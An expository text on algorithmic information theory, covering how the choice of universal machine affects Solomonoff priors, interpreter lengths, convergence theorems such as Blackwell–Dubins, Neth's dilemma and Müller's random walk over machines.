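With a random source, the number of tosses needed also depends on chance. After 3,400 tosses of the 0.6 coin, the standard deviation of the evidence is about 17 bits, so the odds may become even several hundred tosses earlier or later. For small differences, the evidence per observation is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the two probabilities, so reducing the difference from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of tosses needed by about a hundred.

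The average evidence per observation is the relative entropy d(y,z) from the proof of the squared-error bound. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 provides, on average, at least 0.029 bits of evidence for μ over M_U, and dominance limits the total to 100 bits. This is why the 3,400 tosses are close to the earlier limit of 3,470 such predictions.

The evidence an observation gives for hypothesis A over hypothesis B depends only on what the two hypotheses predict, so it is the same on every machine. If one machine's odds for A over B start a million times higher than another's, they are still a million times higher after any amount of data that both hypotheses allow. This difference, about 20 bits, hardly matters once the data have pushed both machines' odds far in the same direction, for example with 200 bits of evidence for A.

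In the last row of the table, there is no evidence to change the odds. Suppose that under one hypothesis every bit is 1, and under another the first million bits are 1 and the rest are 0. For a million observations, the odds between them stay at the value set by the choice of machine, and the next observation eliminates one of them. If two hypotheses agree about all possible data, the odds never change. This doesn't affect predictions, but a person who wants to know which hypothesis is true has only the prior to go on.

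The total error stays within its limit despite such rivals. For every n, M_U gives some weight to the hypothesis that the ones stop after n places. Each such hypothesis can cause a false expectation at only one place before the data eliminate it, and their weights sum to at most 1.

### Why approximations can cost much more

The bounds so far grow in proportion to the length of the interpreter. This proportionality depends on averaging over all hypotheses with exactly the right weights, which no algorithm can do.

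Milovanov studies a predictor that uses only one hypothesis at a time. It selects the computable measure Q that minimises 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), where x is the data so far, and predicts as Q does. Its expected total squared error is finite, but the best limit Milovanov could prove is proportional to K(μ) × 2^(1.5K(μ)). Ten extra bits of complexity multiply this limit by more than 30,000, but add only 3.5 to the limit for M_U. Milovanov does not know of a case where the error is that large and hopes for a tighter limit.

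Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analysed predictors that approximate a universal mixture ξ, such as a neural network trained on sequences drawn from it. They define η as the predictor's expected total excess log loss over ξ on data drawn from ξ. For a source μ with weight w in the mixture, the total squared error of ξ is at most of order log₂(1/w). The bound for the approximation adds a term of order η/w. Since w is about 2^(−K(μ)), this term doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

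They show with a simple construction that the additional term is unavoidable. Suppose that ξ gives the beginning of some computable sequence a probability of 2^(−20). An approximation copies ξ except for the next 1,048 predictions along that sequence, which it replaces with 1/2. Data from ξ start this way only about once in a million, and each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss on average, so η is at most 0.001. But if the true source is that sequence, the approximation makes 1,048 useless predictions in a row. Training on data from ξ would hardly ever reveal the problem.

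The choice of machine matters because it determines which sources are rare. Let c be the most by which the complexity of any source can differ between machines U and V. Changing from U to V can raise the weight 2^(−K) of a source by a factor of up to 2^c. Li and Teng also rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, which can contribute another factor of 2^c, so the weights can rise by a factor of up to 4^c. If a predictor approximates U's mixture and the sources follow V's prior, its average squared error exceeds that of V's exact mixture by at most an amount of order

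c + 4^c η.

If c is 10, their more precise formula limits the excess to about 14 when η is 0 and about 940 when η is 0.001. (They count the squared error for both possible next bits, which doubles the figures for binary data.) The actual excess may be much smaller. If the sources follow U's own prior, the average excess due to the approximation is at most η ln 2, which is less than 0.001 when η is 0.001. But if c is 20, 4^c is about a trillion, and the approximation would have to be accurate to about a trillionth of a bit to keep the second term below 1.

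## How large is the constant?

The interpreter constants in the examples so far, such as 12, 20 and 40 bits, were invented to keep the arithmetic short. For a few pairs of programming languages, people have written real interpreters and measured their lengths in bits. Most of the lengths below run from a few hundred bits to a few thousand, but one is above 160,000.

### Interpreters that people have written

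The shortest ones use the lambda calculus, a notation from mathematical logic in which every program is a function. John Tromp turned this notation into a binary language in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity a concrete definition. *Binary Lambda Calculus* encodes a function definition as 00, the application of one function to another as 01, and a variable as a run of ones followed by a zero. Because the code is self-delimiting, Tromp's universal machine can read a program from the front of its input, recognise where it ends and apply it to the remaining bits, so any program can serve as an interpreter prefix.

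The shortest program, 0010, is the function that returns its input unchanged. If the input starts with these four bits, the machine copies everything after them to its output. The four bits have probability 1/16, so this machine gives every string at least a sixteenth of its uniform probability. Tromp also has a 176-bit self-delimiting program for the endless sequence 0011010100…, which has a 1 at each prime position, counting from zero. By the error bound for computable sequences, a predictor that uses this machine's prior and always chooses the more probable bit makes at most 176 errors over the whole sequence.

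The universal machine takes up 232 bits, or 29 bytes, when written in its own language. Tromp also wrote an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight one-character commands, to run on a variant of the machine that reads and writes whole bytes. The variant's prior therefore can't fall below a Brainfuck-based prior by more than a factor of about 2^829, a number with 250 digits. Tromp presents the interpreter as an example of the invariance theorem. He leaves the opposite direction, an interpreter for the machine's language written in Brainfuck, as an exercise.

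Interpreters for ordinary computers tend to be longer. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) describes a 383-byte program that runs Tromp's binary lambda calculus on a Linux PC. One suggested use is to put this program in front of a file compressed in that language, as an interpreter prefix, so that anyone can unpack the file without installing anything. Tromp's own interpreter in C, which was named "Most functional" in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, takes 650 bytes.

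The length of an interpreter for Lisp, a practical programming language, depends heavily on which features it has to support. *Little Lisp interpreter* explains how to run a small part of Lisp with 116 lines of JavaScript, or about 28,000 bits if a line averages 30 characters of eight bits each. *LambdaLisp* is a much fuller version of Lisp, with strings, classes and 32-bit arithmetic, written as a single lambda calculus expression that fills 42 pages and takes 163,654 bits.

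| Machine that reads the interpreter | What it imitates | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | A machine that copies its input | 4 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | Brainfuck | 829 |
| Linux PC | Binary lambda calculus | 3,064 |
| C | Binary lambda calculus | 5,200 |
| Binary lambda calculus | LambdaLisp | 163,654 |

3,064 bits are enough on the PC only because the processor and the operating system already do a great deal. An interpreter for the PC written in the lambda calculus would have to describe both of them, and would no doubt be far longer. In general, a machine with many built-in features can imitate a simple one with a short program, but the reverse takes a longer program because it must describe every feature.

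Chaitin built his version of the theory on Lisp because he wanted a universal machine whose programs people could run on interesting examples. He thought the pure lambda calculus was more elegant but too slow. *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory* (Chaitin, 1996) describes a machine whose programs start with a Lisp expression, written at eight bits per character and closed by a special end character. Raw binary data follow, and the expression can read them bit by bit.

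With this machine, he can give explicit constants for theorems that are usually stated with an unspecified one. For example, the complexity of a pair of objects is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a constant c. The proof uses the prefix `(cons (eval (read-exp)) (cons (eval (read-exp)) nil))`, which reads and runs a program for each object in turn, then joins the results. The prefix has 53 characters plus an end character, so c is 54 × 8 = 432 bits.

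### Why a published length is only an upper bound

A working interpreter proves that the constant is at most the interpreter's length, but a shorter interpreter may exist. Tromp's 232-bit self-interpreter is an extreme case. It makes the machine imitate itself, which requires no prefix, so the true constant is 0. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, therefore presents his program-size figures as upper bounds.

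Programmers sometimes get a shorter interpreter by changing the machine. Tromp also wrote a 263-bit self-interpreter for combinatory logic, a relative of the lambda calculus that has no variables. *Combinator Golf* reduces this to 236 bits, but it does so in a different language, with a different set of basic operations. Chaitin's 432 bits also depend on such choices. If his Lisp had called its reading command "r" instead of "read-exp", the same prefix would be 14 characters, or 112 bits, shorter.

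No algorithm can find the minimum constant for every pair of machines. The proof resembles Berry's paradox, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) states for numbers described in English. The paradox concerns the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables or fewer. Suitably worded, that phrase itself describes the number in nineteen syllables, which is a contradiction.

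For machines, suppose that an algorithm could compute c(U,V) for a fixed universal machine U and any machine V. We could then write a routine for U that goes through the list of all machines until it finds one whose constant is above a million, and imitates that machine on the rest of the input. The search would succeed, because there are only finitely many prefixes of up to a million bits, and each makes U imitate at most one machine. But the routine is itself an interpreter prefix for the machine it finds. It contains only the supposed algorithm, a search loop and the number one million, which might take a few thousand bits in all. So the constant would be both above a million and at most a few thousand. (If the algorithm were longer than a million bits, a larger number would give the same contradiction.)

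Even searching for better upper bounds on the constant is harder than it is for Kolmogorov complexity. We can show that a program prints x by running it and waiting, but we have to prove that a prefix makes U behave like V on every possible input, and no algorithm can decide this in general.

We usually can't prove that an interpreter is the shortest possible, either. Chaitin's *Elegant Lisp Programs* calls a program elegant if no smaller program has the same output. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements. We can write a program S that lists the system's theorems until it finds one stating that some program longer than S is elegant. S then runs that program and prints its output. If S found such a theorem, the theorem would be false, because S is shorter and has the same output. The system therefore can't prove that any program longer than S is elegant. The argument also works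 for interpreters, since S could instead look for a theorem stating that some interpreter longer than S is the shortest possible, and then run that interpreter on the rest of its input.

Chaitin proved a related theorem with an explicit constant for an earlier version of his Lisp: a formal system whose rules take N bits to program can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above N + 2,359. The same limit applies to lower bounds on interpreter constants when they depend on a string that is complex for one machine and simple for another.

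### How the lengths compare with real data

How much the constant matters depends on the amount of data. Müller points out that applications in artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short strings, for which an additive constant can't be ignored. The table below shows two of the measured lengths divided by the sizes of some possible data sets.

| Data | Size in bits | 829 bits, per bit of data | 163,654 bits, per bit of data |
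|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery or not for 200 patients | 200 | 4.1 | 818 |
| Rain or no rain each day for a century | 36,525 | 0.023 | 4.5 |
| A novel of 500,000 characters | 4,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| A human genome of 3.1 billion letters | 6,200,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.00003 |

As with the uniform prior earlier, a guarantee is useless if it allows an excess of more than one bit per bit of data. Even the 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter is too long to give a useful guarantee for the 200 patients. Its length hardly matters for the weather record, but LambdaLisp is still too long there. Both lengths are negligible for the genome.

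These ratios concern total loss over the whole data set. If a geneticist has billions of letters but wants to choose between two hypotheses that differ on only a few dozen of them, 829 bits can outweigh all the relevant evidence. However, the actual difference between the priors may be much smaller than these upper bounds.

Tromp's bounds for single strings show the same effect of size. The copying program limits the complexity of an n-bit string to n + 4 bits if the machine can detect where its input ends. If the program must be self-delimiting, his bound is 338 bits plus the length of the string when written in a particular self-delimiting code. A ten-bit string takes at most 19 bits in that code, so its bound is at most 357 bits, almost all of which come from the constant.

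### Do small machines agree about short strings?

To study short strings without relying on bounds, Hector Zenil and Jean-Paul Delahaye, later joined by Fernando Soler-Toscano, ran every Turing machine of a given small size on a blank tape. They collected the outputs of the machines that halted and ranked the strings by frequency.

A two-symbol machine with n states has a table of 2n entries. Each entry either writes one of the two symbols and halts the machine, or writes a symbol, moves left or right, and enters one of the n states. That makes 4n + 2 options per entry, so there are 18^8, or about 11 billion, machines with four states. Any four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, so the experimenters could discard those that ran longer. They also produced rankings with cellular automata and Post tag systems, two other models of computation, and found that the rankings were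 correlated.

The rank correlations don't estimate the interpreter constant or show that the choice of machine matters little in practice, because a rank correlation ignores the sizes of the probabilities. If one prior gives three strings the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and another gives them 2^(−10), 2^(−200) and 2^(−3000), the two rankings agree perfectly.

Some of the agreement may also come from how the experimenters chose the machines. Exchanging left and right in a Turing machine's table gives another table of the same size, which prints the mirror image of the original output. In a collection that includes every table of a given size, each string must therefore be exactly as frequent as its reversal. Any other model with this symmetry produces the same ties, even if it differs in other ways.

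More importantly, each collection contains all the small machines of a familiar type and weights them equally, which is itself a choice of description language. Someone could define a type of machine with a built-in instruction that prints 0110100010, and small machines of that type would print this string often. Similar rankings suggest that the models people find natural share certain biases, but they are not evidence about universal machines in general, because nobody would think of using most of those in such an experiment.

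### A machine built around one string

Müller's U_bad, introduced earlier, prints a million-bit random string s if its input starts with 0 and runs the natural machine U_nice if it starts with 1. The probability of s rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) under U_nice to more than 1/2 under U_bad. U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad.

The figure of a million is almost certain but not guaranteed. Counting short programs, as in the first section, shows that a million coin tosses have a less than 2^(−100) chance of producing a string with a program shorter than 999,900 bits. But by Chaitin's theorem, no formal system with rules of, say, 10,000 bits could prove that any particular s has complexity close to a million.

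Müller considers 2^(−1,000,000) clearly a better answer than 1/2 to the question of how probable s is. The difficulty is to say why in mathematical terms, since the theory treats all universal machines alike. (He and others have tried to find a principle that excludes machines like U_bad.)

The example uses a long string to make the contrast dramatic, but a short string needs a much less peculiar machine. Suppose we build the same kind of machine around a ten-bit string, with Tromp's machine as U_nice. The interpreter has to contain the ten bits, a test of the first input bit, and a copy of the 232-bit universal machine to run after a 1. That should take a few hundred bits, fewer than the 829 for Brainfuck. So even if we admitted only machines that Tromp's machine can imitate within 829 bits, we would probably still admit one that prints this ten-bit string more than half the time.

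### The order of the quantifiers

U_bad does not contradict the invariance theorem, because the large constant for U_nice and U_bad covers every string, including s. What the theorem guarantees depends on the order in which we choose the machines, the constant and the string:

- For all universal machines U and V, there is a c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x. This is the theorem.
- There is a c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for all U, V and x. This is false.

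Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

If we fix the string first, we can choose a machine to give it almost any probability. Let x be the data so far, and suppose we want a universal machine that predicts a 1 next with a probability of about 0.3. We design a machine that first reads ten bits, which gives 1,024 possibilities. For 307 of them it prints x followed by 1, and for another 716 it prints x followed by 0. For the last one, it runs a universal machine U on the rest of its input. The new machine is universal because this last ten-bit string is an interpreter prefix for U. It gives x a probability of at least 1,023/1,024, and the probability of a 1 after x is between 0.299 and 0.301. By reading more bits at the start, we can get as close as we like to any other value between 0 and 1.

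Sterkenburg writes that, for a given sequence, the difference between its complexities on two machines, or the ratio between its probabilities, can be "literally anything", depending on which machines we pick. This assumes that we can choose both machines. If we fix U and vary only V, then M_V(x)/M_U(x) can't exceed 1/M_U(x), because no probability is above 1.

Sterkenburg notes that for two machines chosen in advance, the complexity per bit on one approaches that on the other as the sequence grows. The same is true of the average log loss. The corresponding quantity for the probability of a string x of t bits is the t-th root of M_U(x), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that U's prior gave to the successive bits. The means for the two machines differ by a factor of at most 2^(c/t). If c is 829 bits, this bound is about 1.8 after a thousand bits and 1.0006 after a million.

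We can rely on this convergence only if we choose the machine before collecting the data. Otherwise t is already fixed, and our choice of machine can make c arbitrarily large. We could pick a machine like U_bad and describe the data with a single bit. Counting the interpreter's length would remove this advantage, because on U_nice that bit comes after an interpreter of about a million bits. But the interpreter's length depends on the machine that reads it, so we would still need a reference machine chosen without looking at the data.

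## Do priors built on different machines come to agree?

Two people who choose different universal machines before seeing any data can start with very different predictions. A common reply is that the difference hardly matters, because the same data will eventually bring their predictions together. The philosopher Sven Neth, whose *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* came up earlier, calls this the convergence reply. It relies on a theorem about Bayesian learners that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem applies to universal priors, with some care, but it allows exceptions and gives no bound on how long agreement takes.

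### How dominance leads to agreement

Let P and Q be ordinary probability measures on infinite sequences. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. An event can concern the whole sequence, such as "there are infinitely many ones". The *total variation distance* between P and Q, given the data so far, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, this distance tends to zero with Q-probability 1 if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the distance tends to zero with P-probability 1 as well.

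Dominance implies absolute continuity. Suppose P(x) ≥ aQ(x) for some constant a > 0 and every finite string x. We can approximate the probability of any event by adding up the probabilities of suitable initial strings, so P(E) ≥ aQ(E) for every event E. Any event with probability zero under P therefore also has probability zero under Q.

The idea behind the theorem is to follow the ratio Q(x)/P(x) as x grows. If the bits come from P, the expected value of the ratio after the next bit equals its present value:

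P(x0)/P(x) × Q(x0)/P(x0) + P(x1)/P(x) × Q(x1)/P(x1) = Q(x)/P(x).

A quantity with this property is a *martingale*, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A martingale that never goes below zero settles to a limit with probability 1, since otherwise a gambler could profit by buying low and selling high. If P and Q dominate each other, the ratio stays between two positive numbers, so it can't settle at zero. Each new bit multiplies the ratio by Q's probability for that bit divided by P's. Once the ratio has settled, that factor must be close to 1, so the two predictions nearly agree. A longer argument extends this to events that depend on the whole future.

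The ratio of the two priors' probabilities for the data need not approach 1. Sterkenburg considers two universal priors that each give probability 0.9 to a different computable sequence. If the data follow the first sequence, the second prior's probability for the data ends up at most a ninth of the first's. But both priors become nearly certain of each next bit, so their predictions come to agree.

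This argument doesn't depend on the size of the interpreter constant, or even require that one exist. Any two weighted sums of the same list of measures, with all weights positive, are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, because each gives an event probability zero exactly when every measure on the list does. Convergence, like the reliability results discussed earlier, therefore gives no reason to prefer the weights that come from short programs.

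### Normalising first

The theorem applies to measures, but M_U is only a semimeasure, so we have to normalise it first. The usual method, described earlier, rescales the probabilities of the two possible next bits at every step. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, finds the normalised version more convenient for questions about probability.

Neth assumes normalised priors and derives absolute continuity from the fact that M_U dominates M_V. This leaves a gap, because rescaling raises both M_U(x) and M_V(x), and dominance does not limit how much M_V(x) rises. The rescaled prior of U dominates M_V, but this does not show that it dominates the rescaled prior of V.

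We can close the gap with a different normalisation, due to Levin and Vladimir V'yugin and discussed by Sterkenburg. It in effect gives x the probability that U's output begins with x, given that the output never ends. After reading the prefix that makes it interpret V's programs, U prints everything V would print. So the probability that U produces an endless output beginning with x is at least 2^(−c(U,V)) times the probability that V does. Dividing by the total probability of endless output changes only the constant. Priors normalised this way therefore dominate each other, and the theorem applies.

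We can also assume, as usual, that the data come from some computable measure μ. The rescaled priors of U and V both dominate μ, so with μ-probability 1 each comes to agree with μ, and therefore with the other.

Sterkenburg also considers leaving the missing probability in place and treating the end of the sequence as a third symbol. He finds this unsatisfying because agreement becomes trivial once that symbol appears. If a source is certain to stop eventually, even a predictor that never learns would "converge" to it.

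### Sequences on which two priors never agree

"With probability 1" allows exceptions. Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine U there is another universal machine V, and an infinite sequence on which their predictions never converge. (A note in his later survey extends this to every pair of machines, which is too strong. If two machines differ only in that two interpreter prefixes of equal length have changed places, their priors are identical.)

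The proof uses a sequence α that Hutter and Muchnik build one bit at a time in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007). The n-th bit is 0 if M_U assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n) to the string so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. The probabilities of the two continuations can't add up to more than that of the string itself, so M_U never gives the first n bits of α a probability above 2^(−n), which is the probability a fair coin gives them. This makes α *Martin-Löf random*, meaning it passes every effective statistical test for fair coin flips.

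No algorithm can compute α, but an algorithm can approach it from below. As the estimates of M_U rise, the estimate of α, read as a binary number, never falls. Hutter and Muchnik use this to define a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, which gives x the probability that a run of fair coin flips begins with x and, read as a binary number, is smaller than α.

Wherever α continues with 01, ν is certain of the 0, because any sequence with a 1 at that place would be larger than α. At these places, ν also gives the string so far at least a quarter of the probability that M_U gives it. Now let V be a machine with the prior

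M_V = (8/9)ν + (1/9)M_U.

At each of these places, ν contributes at least two thirds of M_V's probability for the string so far. If M_U gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, M_V gives it at least 5/6. Because α is random, it continues with 01 at about a quarter of all places, however far we go. M_U's probability for the 0 at these places stays below a fixed number less than 1, so the difference between the two predictions does not tend to zero. The ratio M_V(x)/M_U(x) stays within its bounds but does not converge.

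Hutter and Muchnik used their mixture to show that some universal priors fail to converge to the true probabilities on some random sequences. Tor Lattimore and Hutter later showed that this is true of every universal mixture. Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a lower semicomputable predictor that converges on every random sequence, for every computable measure, but it does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

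Every computable measure gives these exceptional sequences a total probability of zero, so they matter only if the data come from a source that no algorithm can describe. The theorem can't rule out such a source. Sterkenburg notes that two universal predictors can each assign probability 1 to their coming to agree, even though there are sequences on which they don't. The probability 1 in the theorem is likewise calculated from the priors themselves.

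*Convergence of opinions* (2023) gives a version that assumes no source for the data. Either two forecasters' predictions converge in total variation, or a bettor can discredit at least one of them by winning money against its forecasts. The example of α is consistent with this, because someone who knew the exact values of M_U could calculate every bit of α in advance and win without limit against M_U's forecasts, although no algorithm can supply those values.

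### Agreement without a deadline

Carnap's inductive logic provides a useful comparison. After k ones in n observations, one family of his rules gives the next 1 a probability of

(k + λ/2)/(n + λ),

where a larger λ makes the rule respond more slowly to data. Sterkenburg points out that any two of these rules converge to the same predictions on every sequence. We can even calculate when. After 1,000 observations, the rules with λ = 2 and λ = 10 differ by less than 0.004, whatever the observations were.

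There is no such deadline for universal priors. On almost every sequence, two priors agree to within 0.01 from some point on, but that point depends on the sequence. The squared-error bound from earlier limits the expected number of bad predictions, but not when they occur. Hutter and Muchnik prove that the actual number is also very unlikely to go far above such a limit. They measure the discrepancy between a prediction and the truth by taking the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities for each possible next bit, squaring the differences and adding them up. The discrepancy is about 0.01 if the prediction is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. If M_U dominates the true source with constant 2^(−100), the expected number of predictions with a discrepancy of at least 0.01 is at most 6,931. The chance of more than 8,931 such predictions is below 1 in 20,000.

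The theorem is also about differences between probabilities, not their ratios. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source that, after only zeros, produces a 1 at the n-th place with probability 1/(2n³). M_U gives that 1 a probability of at least a constant times 1/n². Both probabilities tend to zero, so their difference does too, but the ratio of M_U's probability to the true one grows without bound.

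### Green, grue and the thousandth emerald

Goodman's puzzle about green and grue emeralds shows what long-run agreement leaves open. Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. Every emerald is green under the green hypothesis, while under the grue hypothesis the first thousand are green and the rest are blue.

Let U be an ordinary machine, and let V be a machine that runs U's programs but flips every output bit after the thousandth. The table shows how each machine can produce the two sequences.

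| Hypothesis | Program on U | Program on V |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Print 0 forever | Print 0 a thousand times, then 1 forever |
| Grue | Print 0 a thousand times, then 1 forever | Print 0 forever |

The simple program produces green on U and grue on V. A routine that flips every bit after the thousandth makes U imitate V, and the same routine makes V imitate U, because flipping a bit twice restores it. The two interpreter constants are therefore exactly equal, and might be only a hundred bits or so. We can't dismiss V as the machine with an arbitrary counter built in, because a user of V could describe U in the same way.

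For any string x, M_V(x) is the probability M_U assigns to x with every bit after the thousandth flipped. The two priors therefore agree exactly on strings of up to a thousand bits, so their users make identical predictions for the first thousand emeralds. If all of these are green and M_U then gives the next one a 0.999 probability of being green, M_V gives it a 0.999 probability of being blue. This does not contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because total variation distance takes the whole future into account. After several hundred green emeralds, the users still agree about the next one, but they may already disagree sharply about number 1,001.

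Both hypotheses predict a thousand green emeralds with certainty, so those observations can't change the odds between them. Emerald number 1,001 eliminates one of the hypotheses. If it is green, V's user loses about ten bits on that prediction and soon starts to expect green. The total extra loss can't exceed the interpreter constant. But a machine whose switch comes after a million emeralds would have matched U's predictions so far and will differ from them later. However many green emeralds we have seen, some universal machine assigns a high probability to the next one being blue.

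Sterkenburg writes that a prior answers Goodman's riddle "by stipulation". Choosing a prior means choosing which patterns to extend and how strongly.

### Neth's dilemma

No algorithm can compute a universal prior, and its defenders usually reply that we can use a computable approximation, such as one that stops searching for programs after a fixed time. Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that both this reply and the convergence reply have some merit, but he objects that nobody can rely on both at once.

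Suppose a computable approximation p is an ordinary probability measure. Then p gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's diagonal argument. Another approximation, q, may give that sequence positive probability. In that case q is not absolutely continuous with respect to p, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not guarantee that the two will come to agree.

Two priors from the first section illustrate this. Let p be the uniform prior, and let q put half its probability on the uniform prior and half on the hypothesis that every bit is 1. After enough ones, q gives probability close to 1 to the outcome that all the remaining bits are ones, but p gives that outcome probability zero. As the run of ones grows, the total variation distance between their predictions for the remaining bits tends to 1, the largest possible value.

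Neth calls this outcome polarisation and uses a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart to show that the problem is general. If q is not absolutely continuous with respect to p, then q assigns a positive probability to polarisation. In the example, that probability is 1/2, whereas the uniform prior assigns probability 1 to agreement.

Approximations can differ because they start from different machines, or because they approximate the same machine's prior in different ways. The second kind of difference would remain even if everyone agreed on the right machine. So a defender must either keep the uncomputable priors, which have the guarantee but nobody can use, or use computable ones and lose the guarantee.

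The two priors in this example polarise because p leaves out the true hypothesis, which limits the argument. If both approximations dominate the true source, each comes to agree with it and therefore with the other. Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to be absolutely continuous with respect to each other. He objects that they would then all give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences, which is the kind of prior assumption that universal priors were meant to avoid.

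This assumption can be fairly modest, however. Consider all predictors that must produce their n-th prediction within a number of steps polynomial in n, and that predict 1/2 whenever they run out of time. An algorithm can list these predictors and compute a weighted sum of them. Ordinary computers can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown, so people who use different computers would get the same predictors, though with different weights. As shown above, the same list with positive weights is enough for absolute continuity, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies again. But these priors can miss patterns that take longer to compute. Neth's argument seems decisive against a computable prior that can learn every computable pattern, but weaker against the hope that sensible approximations will agree about patterns that people could compute in practice.

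### Replies to the dilemma

Neth anticipates the reply that the person's prior is M_U itself, and that a computable approximation is only a tool for estimating it. The guarantee that M_U and M_V come to agree would then still hold. Neth concedes that this would avoid the dilemma, but he doubts that a person or machine could have an uncomputable prior. He finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one.

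An argument in Sterkenburg's survey makes this reply even harder to defend. To make a prediction in time, someone has to decide when to stop improving the estimate and use it. If an algorithm makes that decision, the predictor is computable and no longer universal. If no algorithm can make it, M_U is not within practical reach after all. The tool view may preserve agreement between two ideal priors, but it does not guarantee that people's actual predictions will agree.

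Neth seems to have drawn few published responses. Sterkenburg discusses the dilemma in a note and accepts its underlying observation that two approximations need not converge even when the source is computable. He also thinks that "approximate a universal prior" is nearly empty advice. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within a given search limit, so the predictor counts as an approximation of that machine's prior. By this standard, even the uniform prior approximates a universal prior. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

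Neth does not think his argument creates a new problem for subjective Bayesians, who think a prior expresses personal assumptions. He quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who accepted that honest people might communicate freely, reason correctly and still disagree. On this view, two people whose approximations polarise have made different assumptions about the world, and neither has necessarily made a mistake.

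## Can one machine be singled out as the natural one?

Most people would choose U_nice over U_bad, the machine with a million random bits built in. If a mathematical principle justified that preference, everyone could use the same machine, or machines that differ very little, and the constant would matter little. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem on its list, and probably the hardest. Müller made the most ambitious attempt to solve it.

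### A random walk over machines

Müller started from the idea that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, as U_bad is for U_nice. If so, a process in which machines imitate each other at random should spend most of its time at natural ones.

The process feeds a universal machine U one bit at a time, and each bit makes it behave like another machine, as described earlier. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, because U has an interpreter prefix for some other universal machine, and U must still be universal after reading the first bit of that prefix. If both bits lead to universal machines, a fair coin decides between them. Otherwise the process takes the one that does. From U_bad, it always moves to U_nice, because after a 0 the machine can print only s and so isn't universal. To return, it would have to take about a million particular bits in a row.

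A walk between two machines, A and B, illustrates what Müller hoped for. Suppose the walk moves from A to B with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise stays at A, while from B it always moves to A. In the long run, it spends an average of 1,000 steps at A for every step at B, wherever it starts. The shares 1,000/1,001 and 1/1,001 form a *stationary distribution*, which means that if we draw a machine from it and take one step, the new machine has the same distribution.

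If the walk over all universal machines had a stationary distribution μ, we could average over the machines:

P(s) = Σ μ(U) P_U(s),

where P_U(s) is the probability that U prints s. This average would not depend on anyone's choice of machine, and −log₂ P(s) would be a machine-independent measure of complexity.

### Why the walk never settles

Müller proved that no such distribution exists. He constructed a chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which the probability of passing from each machine to the next is high and quickly approaches 1.

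M₁ cuts its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. It looks for the first block that contains only zeros and runs an ordinary universal machine U on everything after it. For example, if the input is 1 01 000 1101, the third block is all zeros, so M₁ runs U on 1101. If no block is all zeros, M₁ prints a 1 for each complete block.

M₂ is the machine that M₁ becomes after reading a 1, M₃ is the machine that M₂ becomes after reading any two bits except 00, and so on. In general, M_i reads a block of i bits, then becomes U if the bits are all zeros and M_(i+1) otherwise. Only one of the 2^i possible blocks is all zeros, so M_i becomes M_(i+1) with probability 1 − 2^(−i).

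Every machine in the chain is universal, because i zeros make M_i imitate U. They are also all different, because M_i prints i − 1 ones if it receives no more input.

| Machine | Probability of passing to the next | Probability that a walk from M₁ has followed the chain this far |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| M₂ | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| M₃ | 7/8 | 0.328 |
| M₄ | 15/16 | 0.308 |
| M₁₀ | 1,023/1,024 | 0.289 |

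The numbers in the last column approach the infinite product (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, which is about 0.2888. So with probability at least 0.288, a walk that starts at M₁ follows the chain forever and never returns.

The same is true each time the walk returns to M₁, so on average it visits M₁ fewer than four times in infinitely many steps, and its long-run share of time there is zero. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, a standard theorem about such processes implies that its share of time at every other machine is also zero. These shares can't add up to 1, so there is no stationary distribution.

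Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself. The chain also undermines the idea behind the walk, since a machine can be easy to imitate just because another strange machine resembles it. For example, M₁₀₀₀ is very strange in that it needs at least a thousand zeros in a row before it runs U, yet M₉₉₉ imitates it after almost any 999 bits.

### Machines that reset

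Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, we choose a short string u and a universal machine U, and modify every machine so that it resets whenever u appears in the input and behaves like U from then on. If u has ten bits, the walk has a probability of at least 1/1,024 of reaching the modified version of U within the next ten bits, whichever machine it is at. The walk therefore keeps returning to that machine, and in the long run spends at least 1/1,024 of its steps there.

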